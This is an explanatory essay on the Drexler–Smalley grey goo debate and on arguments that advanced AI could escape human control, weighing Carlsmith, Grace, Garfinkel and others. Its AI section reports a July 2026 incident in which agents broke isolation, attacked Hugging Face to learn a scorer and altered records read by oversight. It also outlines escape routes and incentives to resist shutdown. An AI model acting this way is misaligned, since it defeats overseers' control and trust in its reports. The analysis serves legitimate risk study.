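In 1986, Drexler also warned of a danger that became known as grey goo. He wrote that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones, and tough "bacteria" that ate anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

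The speed comes from repeated doubling. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself in an hour. After 40 hours, its descendants weigh about a gram. After 100 hours, they weigh about a trillion tonnes, which is roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth.

However, the same calculation gives an absurd answer for real bacteria. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, and at that rate one cell's descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They never do, because they run out of food. So to cause a grey goo disaster, a machine that could copy itself in a laboratory would also have to find raw materials in nature, break them down, get enough energy and survive. Drexler thought that tougher materials would give such machines an advantage over living things, but this was the least supported part of his argument.

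### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley asked how soon anyone would see Drexler's tiny robots and replied that the "simple answer is never".

Smalley imagined a robot arm picking up an atom and inserting it into a structure. The strength of each chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so the robot would need an extra arm to control each of those atoms. But the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, and the arms' fingers are made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. In what he called the "sticky fingers" problem, the atom would also bond to the finger holding it, so the robot often couldn't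 release it in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He said he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need to be held one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, he argued, and assemblers wouldn't need them either.

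Smalley's description was unfair to Drexler's technical work, though readers could easily have got the same impression from *Engines of Creation*, whose first chapter opens with a quotation about structuring matter "atom by atom". But to show that assemblers were impossible, as he claimed, Smalley needed an objection to every design that might work, and his objection to fingers ruled out only designs that used them.

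Smalley then argued that larger building blocks would be even harder to control, since each contains several atoms. He also took Drexler's comparison with enzymes as a proposal to use them. He asked whether each robot would contain a living cell to supply the enzymes, and how the robot would detect damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so the robot couldn't make steel, silicon crystals or anything else that water would spoil. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme chemistry he knew of that worked without water.

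The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reported this as an admission that assemblers could use enzyme-like tools. Smalley had accepted that such tools could do precise chemistry, but only to argue that they couldn't make most of what Drexler had promised.

In his next letter, Drexler said that computers in his factories would control conveyors and positioning devices, which would assemble small parts and join them into larger ones. The factories would contain no enzymes, cells or swarms of roaming robots. In a flask, molecules meet at every angle, and a chemist relies on some sites reacting more readily than others. A positioning device could press a molecule repeatedly against one chosen site, at the best angle, and keep it away from the others. Drexler calculated that such a device could perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

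A diagram printed with the letters showed how a tool might release a carbon fragment that was stuck to it. The tool would push the fragment into place, twist a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds between them, and pull away to break the other. This was a specific answer to the objection about stickiness, but it was a design on paper for a single reaction.

Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had written that engineers could then choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley replied that the reactions that worked reliably might make "a very, very short list". This was better than his "fat fingers" objection because it concerned what Drexler had proposed. Drexler could have answered it with a long list of reactions that worked in the laboratory, but nobody had one. Smalley then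 treated the lack of a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow.

By this time Smalley and Drexler were arguing about different machines. Smalley was disputing the possibility of a self-replicating robot that might spread around the world, while Drexler was defending the idea of a desktop factory. Each also thought the other was endangering the public. Smalley, who had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme, wrote that Drexler had "scared our children". Drexler thought that wrongly calling the technology impossible would leave the United States unprepared.

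### Whether Smalley's argument proves too much

Richard Jones, a physicist who doubted that Drexler's programme would succeed, nevertheless rejected a central part of Smalley's case. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he argued that it would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. (MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology.)

Smalley had said that reacting atoms can move in so many ways that a robot arm couldn't guide them along the right path. Jones pictured the possible arrangements of the atoms as a landscape in which height represents energy, with the starting materials in one valley, the product in another, and a mountain pass between them. Molecules in a flask usually take the pass without guidance, because going over the surrounding peaks would need far more energy. Fixing one molecule to a surface reduces the number of ways it can move, which should make the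 right path easier to follow.

Jones also cited an experiment published the year before Smalley's article. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues made biphenyl from two molecules of iodobenzene, using the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag the pieces together and join them. Jones suspected that Smalley's reasoning would have ruled this out. He added that the experimenters had worked at about −253°C and had needed to inject electrons as well as push, so the result doesn't show that pushing alone is enough, or that many other reactions would work.

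Smalley's claim that enzymes need water also had problems. A reader who commented on Jones's post pointed out that chemists had been studying enzymes without water for two decades, though this doesn't show that enzymes could build a computer.

Jones still expected Drexler's machines to be much harder to build than their supporters thought. A reader who saw that Smalley's argument was flawed should have become less sure that assemblers were impossible, but had no new evidence that anyone could build them.

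### What the institutions concluded

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop as part of a joint study completed in 2004. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles already being made might harm human health. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark", but held that a radical form of nanotechnology could bring great benefits.

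The US Congress ordered a review of how feasible it was to manufacture things by molecular self-assembly, in which parts drift together and stick without anyone placing them. The review committee chose to consider Drexler's more ambitious proposals too. Its report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that his arguments used accepted science but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it, and the necessary tools didn't exist. The committee compared the work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which turned out to be right, and to current studies of "space elevators", which nobody had built.

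The committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency of such machines "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The error rate illustrates why this unpredictability matters. Suppose that making a copy takes a billion steps and that errors occur independently.

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 22,000 |
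| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |

Cutting the error rate a hundredfold can turn a machine that almost never copies itself perfectly into one that usually does. Not every error would be fatal, and Drexler planned for spare parts that could take over from faulty ones. But calculations have to be very accurate to show which of these two cases applies, and nobody had a machine to check them against.

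By 2006, then, the different parts of Drexler's argument had very different support.

| Claim | Main evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines can follow instructions and copy themselves | Living cells | Examples that didn't work like cells |
| A machine can put reactive molecules where it wants them | Slow experiments with microscope tips | Speed, reliability and a wide range of reactions |
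| Such machines could build tough copies of themselves | Calculations and computer models | The tools, and a detailed plan for making them |
| The copies could overrun the biosphere | Comparison with living organisms | A working design, and any test against living competitors |

Further letters between Drexler and Smalley could hardly have filled the gaps in the last column. The committee recommended funding experiments that would link the abstract models to something measurable.

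### Later progress and what it tested

Engineers have since achieved part of the first stage. In 1986, biochemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, and some saw little hope of designing new ones soon. Drexler argued, correctly, that engineers needn't wait for such predictions, because they could choose proteins that would fold predictably. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein that folded, as designed, into a shape unknown in nature. Reliable predictions for most natural proteins came only around 2020, with the AI system AlphaFold.

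Success with protein design makes it more plausible that engineers could take the next step and build machines from designed proteins. It provides little evidence about whether those machines could make tougher ones, and none about whether the tougher machines could survive in a forest.

The long wait for assemblers is also weaker evidence against their feasibility than it seems. Suppose that in 1986 a reader gave Drexler's machines a 50% chance of being feasible. The reader might also have thought that, even if they were feasible, there was a 90% chance that nobody would build one within twenty years, since the project was difficult and had little funding. After twenty years without an assembler, the reader's estimate of feasibility should have fallen only to 47%. If the reader had instead seen a 50% chance that someone would build a feasible assembler in that time, the estimate should have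 fallen to 33%. Only people who had confidently predicted early success should have lowered their estimates a great deal.

### A different design with a different risk

Meanwhile, Drexler had changed his mind about what people would build. In a later comment on an article about grey goo, he wrote that his 1986 statements concerned ideas that were "thoroughly obsolete a few years later", when he published *Nanosystems*. He also said that the popular scenarios were fantasies that had grown out of different statements. This somewhat understates his own role, since he had written about turning the biosphere to dust.

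In 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised its argument that manufacturing with molecular machines would be simpler and more efficient if the machines didn't replicate themselves. A desktop factory could still make parts for another factory, so production could grow quickly. But it would depend on people to supply power and prepared chemicals, and it wouldn't need to move around or digest leaves. A free-living machine would need those abilities, which would make it worse at manufacturing. Open Philanthropy (2015), a funder that interviewed Drexler, recorded the same distinction between the capabilities in his first book and those in *Nanosystems*.

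The new design can lower the risk of grey goo a great deal without making molecular manufacturing any less feasible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone eventually builds such machines, and a 10% chance that free-living ones would get out of control. If all useful machines had to be free-living, the risk would be 5%. If only one project in a hundred would make free-living machines, the risk would be 0.05%. These numbers are only an illustration, but two people could use them and agree about every point of chemistry while their estimates differed by a factor of 100. (The argument about advanced AI has also changed as the designs have.)

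The lower figure covers only what manufacturers would want to build. Someone else might want a free-living replicator as a weapon, and widespread desktop factories might make one easier to build. Drexler's own worry had moved from accidents to competition between countries. He told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would be so powerful that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. Governments that believed him would have a reason to develop it quickly, even if nobody had shown that the factories were safe.

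## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could notice people's efforts to destroy it and look for a way round them. A self-replicating nanomachine couldn't have done this, though it might have spread faster than people could destroy it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such an AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

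The argument for this danger is about sixty years old. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea in the 2000s as "recursive self-improvement". In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would share some intermediate aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

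Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in five steps. Slightly rearranged, the premises are:

1. People can build machines that far exceed human ability.
2. Progress may become very fast once AI systems do the work of improving AI.
3. Capable systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
4. Most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
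5. Humans could then lose control for good.

A system has a goal, in this sense, if it reliably acts in ways that bring about some outcome. It needn't have feelings or wish anyone harm. Some versions of the argument don't need premise 2. Carlsmith thinks fast progress would make the danger worse, but his version also applies if progress is gradual.

### Machines far more capable than people

Carlsmith starts from the limits of the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in the same time. The skull also limits the brain's size, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse, and its owner can copy whatever it has learned. Even critics of the argument tend to accept that better minds are possible. One critic, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, thinks it is at least physically possible for machines to do everything people can do, and perhaps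 do it much better (Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*).

People disagree more about how much power greater intelligence would bring. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of other people shared their discoveries and learned to work together. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society, especially if the society has AI tools of its own.

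Grace gives part of the reply herself. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating with each other, so they might have both the intelligence and the advantages that made Bob powerful.

By 2026, the evidence on AI's abilities was mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but usually failed at complex debugging. An optimisation problem comes with a score that shows at once whether a change helped. Success at such problems tells us little about whether a model could win a war or run a company, where there is no such score.

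### Whether AI could speed up its own development

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow automatically once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, show why it might not. More capable AI systems help to find better algorithms, which make the systems more capable still, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

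They measure each effect by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of new ones. Suppose the direct effect is 0.6, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes systems 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9, so progress gradually slows even though AI is improving AI. If a 1% gain in capability instead sped up research by 1%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In industries from farming to computer chips, the direct effect alone is well below 1.

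Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI ability. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times for gains of 9%. The feedback therefore seems too weak so far to sustain acceleration, but they think it has been getting stronger.

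The 9% is a rough figure. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at about 4 times. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures can all be accurate, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times faster, research overall is only about 1.8 times faster. The rest may involve steps that AI can't speed up much, such as waiting for computing power to run experiments.

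Fast progress does not prove that AI systems are strongly accelerating their own improvement. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. Much of this drop happened before AI systems could help with the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence for or against self-amplification.

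Two of Cunningham's team call their numbers very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They describe several bottlenecks that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data and computing power. But they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that fully automated self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI, though Anthropic is among the companies automating AI development.

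A self-sustaining acceleration could still be slow enough for people to respond. Grace points out that technology has long helped to improve technology, so to support the frightening version of premise 2, someone would have to show that the feedback loop is fast, not just that it exists.

### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Carlsmith worries that many different goals could produce the same good scores, and that the developer can't see which one the system has ended up with. An older version of the worry is that people can't say exactly what they want. For instance, a system told to maximise the number of smiling people might do better by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles.

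Garfinkel and Grace reply that machines are good at learning things that people can't specify. Nobody can write down exactly what a face looks like, but a trained system can draw convincing ones. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single value such as boredom out of an AI system's goals could ruin the future. Grace answers that this is like drawing a face and forgetting the nose, which a child might do but a trained system almost never does. If AI systems learned human values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between people's values.

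The usual answer is that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and it wouldn't start trying to win just because it had learned that people prefer winning. Grace accepts that a system might learn to act as if it had the intended goal while having a different one, which could be almost anything, but she doesn't know how likely this is.

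An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and they joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

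The incident shows that AI systems can do things their developers clearly don't want, even while recognising that those things are out of bounds. But it is weaker evidence about the systems' goals. The agents were trying to pass the test, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked them to do, though they used methods that nobody intended. Premise 3 requires systems to have unintended goals that last beyond a single task, and agents could have the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe without having any such goals.

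We also can't tell from the incident how common such behaviour is. Only a small minority of the agents took part, but many of the others may never have received an impossible task or found the messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, though they say these systems are often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A fault in one company's training would be much less alarming than a tendency that appears however developers train their systems.

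### Resources and resistance to correction

Bostrom called the fourth premise instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps it achieve another goal. A system that is switched off can't finish its task, so almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid being switched off. Similar reasoning applies to gaining resources and to stopping people from changing its goals.

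Grace objects that a reason to seek power isn't always a strong one. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would presumably help, but trying to take it over would require an absurd amount of effort for that purpose. The same is true of nearly everything people want. A system whose only goal is to win its current chess game has no use for power next year. An AI system might also lack the kind of goal that the premise assumes. Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house without ever searching for new ways to do so.

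The reply is that taking power might be much easier for a very capable system than for a person. Grace accepts this but asks whether it would be so much easier that a plan nobody would consider becomes the best one available. Nobody has measured how much easier it would be. Companies will also want systems that can pursue long projects and overcome obstacles, and the premise applies best to those systems. However, Grace expects customers to avoid systems that pursue their instructions too ruthlessly, because those would cause expensive trouble long before they threatened anyone's life.

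Some of what the agents did in July fits the premise on a small scale. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to alter those records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Nobody had asked the agents to interfere with oversight, but doing so seemed useful for passing.

However, the agents were pursuing a test score, and their activity declined once many of their runs had ended. Trying to pass a test is very different from trying to survive or control resources indefinitely. Some agents even risked their own scores to gain information for the group, which one would not expect if each was simply maximising its own result.

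### Losing control

Even if some very capable systems do seek power, they would still have to succeed. To illustrate the difficulty of stopping them, *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes a powerful robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle round it and told it to stay inside. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a helper that the rule doesn't mention, or rub out the chalk. Real barriers would be stronger, but they too would be part of a world that the system could change.

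Carlsmith doesn't think such a system would necessarily win. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems that steal money or manipulate people, and these might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But if AI systems improve very quickly, people will have less time to learn from the smaller failures. Careful companies may also lose business to careless ones, and a system with long-term goals might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding.

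Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals such as profit that differ from what people in general want, they seek resources and influence, and they can do far more than any individual. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should already have destroyed humanity. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who need food and air and can refuse to follow orders. In Grace's view, the defender must then add those differences to the argument and show that they are large enough to matter.

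She adds that AI systems might be clever but still lack money, legal rights and people's trust. If AI systems do only a tiny share of the world's thinking at first, and spend most of it on the tasks people give them, people may have decades to get used to dealing with AI attempts to gain power.

The July incident is relevant to Grace's view that power comes mainly from cooperation, because the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. It also shows that a leading developer can try and fail to isolate its systems, though it doesn't show that people can't regain control afterwards. Carlsmith would call it a warning shot, and its implications for the future depend partly on how companies and governments respond.

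Grace concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about but doesn't see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Vague concepts and missing critics

Garfinkel raised broader doubts in 2018, at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He noted that nearly all the published case for catastrophic AI accidents came from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of it predated modern machine learning and relied on toy examples and abstract concepts such as "general intelligence" and "optimisation power". In the best-known example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise the production of paperclips, and it turns the whole world into paperclips.

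He found it hard to connect the paperclip story with real AI research. In the story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, and its owner then gives it a goal. Researchers in 2018 usually chose a goal first and then trained a system to get better at it. This criticism is now weaker in one respect, because developers train a language model on a vast range of text before users tell it in words what to do, which is closer to the story. But these models are also good at understanding what an instruction means, so a system that follows its instructions as literally as the one in the story looks less plausible than it did.

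Garfinkel also said that hardly any expert sceptics had gone through the argument in writing and explained where it failed. Many AI researchers who heard a summary found it implausible. Grace's list of counterarguments partly filled this gap four years later. But in 2025, Swoboda and colleagues still found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the case against the argument, although critics often appeared in newspapers and on social media. The lack of rebuttals doesn't make the argument much more likely to be sound, because people who reject an early step seldom study the rest.

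His last worry was what he called justification drift. If a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Carlsmith replies that for him and many others, the main idea has hardly changed. They still think that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were wrong, might have an incentive to disempower people, and this idea never depended on sudden jumps in ability.

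That is a good answer for anyone who never relied on sudden jumps. People who did should have become less worried when they stopped expecting sudden jumps, unless they had found other evidence of danger by then. Drexler's change of design, for example, could have lowered the risk of grey goo a hundredfold without any change in the chemistry. So we should check whether people's estimates changed along with their reasons.

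Garfinkel didn't claim to have refuted anything. He pointed out that he wasn't a technical researcher and that people in the field had unpublished arguments he couldn't assess. He was also fairly optimistic about the value of AI safety work, since fewer than a hundred people were then doing it with the long term in mind.

### Whether the argument could be proved wrong

Critics sometimes say the argument is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Believers treat it as a warning if an AI system behaves badly, but if it behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its real goals or isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous.

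This has some merit, but a believer can't consistently treat both results as bad news. Suppose a safe system would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that can often recognise tests would pass it 95% of the time. A reader starts with a 10% probability that the system is dangerous. A failure would be 5 times as likely from a dangerous system, so it should raise the probability to about 36%. A pass should lower it, but only to about 9.6%, so passing is evidence of safety, though very weak evidence. Likewise, anyone who became more worried because of the incident in July should have become slightly less worried if similar tests had gone smoothly.

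Some observations would be stronger evidence. For nearly every gap Grace finds in the argument, she describes what the world would look like if the gap mattered. For example, companies might find it easy to build systems that transform information without pursuing goals. Systems trained to care about what people care about might do so, as far as anyone could tell. Capable agents might be widespread but show interest only in the near future. Each of these would weaken a different premise, and people could observe them before knowing whether humanity survives.

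The conclusion itself is harder to test. Carlsmith limited his claims to the years before 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to see them confirmed or refuted. But a catastrophe would settle the question too late to be useful. Nobody can check what would happen if someone built a superintelligent machine until someone does. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people shouldn't test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Biologists face a similar problem with mirror bacteria.

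### Why a formal model may be out of reach

When an experiment is too dangerous to run, researchers can use theory instead, as physicists did to rule out the ignition of the atmosphere. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would have to contain before it could help settle the argument about AI. They take no position on whether the danger is real.

They begin with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their extreme version, pursuing almost any goal as far as possible would lead to human extinction. This claim is narrower than premises 1 to 5, because it assumes a system of unlimited power and leaves aside whether anyone could build one.

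To explain their method, they imagine someone who has pointed a rocket at the Moon and a critic who says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model can help settle this dispute even if it is wrong about many things, but it has to include the Moon's motion, because that is what the two disagree about.

They then go through the argument for extinction in the same way. It assumes that human values are hard to specify, so a model in which the system chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" is useless. It also assumes that a system could take almost anything apart for resources, so most of the model's world has to be open to change. The model must also include something that represents human extinction and some way for the system to get round its restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself or acting in ways its designer didn't foresee.

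Researchers would also have to solve the model, which means finding the best strategy for each goal and proving that it is the best. They can do this for some simple kinds of poker, but poker cannot represent extinction. A perfect simulation of the real world would contain everything the argument needs, but nobody could solve it. Each required feature seems to make a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all of them may be too hard for anyone to solve. Extinction from AI might then be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

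Kovarik and colleagues suggest this is possible but don't claim to have proved it. The atmosphere is also very complicated, but physicists could settle their question mainly by comparing heat gained with heat lost. Someone might find a similar shortcut for AI. Kovarik and colleagues also leave open whether researchers could divide the question about AI into parts and study each with a simpler model.

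### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by judgement, without a model or a test. He defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, which is broader than the extinction that Kovarik and colleagues discuss. He divided the argument into six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. They concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power.

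His estimate in 2021 was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The table shows what happens to the result if one probability is 10 percentage points lower or higher and the rest stay the same.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
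| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
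| The first five all change together | | 1.8% | 12% |

Each change has little effect alone, but small changes in the same direction add up to a nearly sevenfold difference between the lowest and highest results. Someone generally a little more pessimistic than Carlsmith could easily get 12%, even if they seemed to have no major disagreement with him about any single step. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

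In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI alone can't explain the increase. If the first premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the overall estimate would be only about 8%.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which is the second half of the argument-failure formula. AI systems might take power even if one of the six premises were false, for example if someone built them out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two.

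He also had two reasons to doubt the whole exercise. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. And most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He says he tried to allow for both in his estimates but found this difficult. Neither doubt belongs to a particular premise, so readers can't tell from the table how much they changed his estimates.

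### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's tend to give probabilities that are much too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them until the event seems almost impossible. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won. A single surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but it is easy to see how the method could mislead.

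One problem is that people don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are inherently hard to control. If they are, each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each premise then has a 45% chance, and multiplying three of these gives about 9%. The correct answer is

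(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) ≈ 26%.

Multiplying the three premises' separate probabilities is a mistake because the first premise, if true, would be strong evidence that control is hard, which would make the other two more likely. Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. But he admits that people find it hard to properly imagine the earlier premises being true.

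People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%. If six premises each have a 99% chance of being true, all six will be true 94% of the time. A cautious person who never goes above 90% would get at most 53%. Dividing the argument into more premises lowers the answer further, even if nobody has learned anything new. Yudkowsky's other complaint is that there may be several routes to the same outcome, which is why Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound.

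Carlsmith replies that some events do need many things to happen, and that putting them all into one or two premises only hides this. The single claim that "a superintelligent machine would take over" assumes that someone would build the machine, that it would want to take over and that nobody could stop it. A listener who finds each step plausible may accept the conclusion without noticing how many things must all happen. Long chains of premises therefore encourage overconfidence in people who don't multiply the probabilities of the steps, and may lead those who do to estimates that are too low.

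The answer can also depend on which outcome someone divides into stages. A pessimist could list six things that must all go well for humanity to keep control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of survival is 26%. This estimate could be too low for the same reasons Yudkowsky gives for distrusting low estimates of disaster.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated both versions in terms of things going well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because he already knew his first answer and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Estimates from people who had seen only one version would better test whether the number of premises matters.

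Near-certainty of disaster also requires very high confidence in the premises, since five probabilities must average about 99% to multiply to 95%. Someone could defend such figures by arguing that the premises support one another, or that many different routes lead to disaster. But the evidence from 2026 is far too weak to justify 99% for premise 3 or premise 4, so most of that confidence would have to come from the reasoning itself.

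## Whether anyone is an expert on the future of intelligence

Carlsmith once put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent machine would almost certainly kill everyone. Both have studied the argument for years. A reader who can't tell which of them is right would normally ask an expert, but it isn't obvious that anyone can be an expert on the future of intelligence.

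The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for showing how often such judgements are wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose judgements were remarkably good. Although they expected to disagree, they agreed on two conditions for skill in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). There must be regular patterns to learn, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

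Researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions, according to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it. They can learn to do this because the early signs are real and they soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares also get plenty of feedback, but they can learn little from it because share prices already reflect whatever public information could predict.
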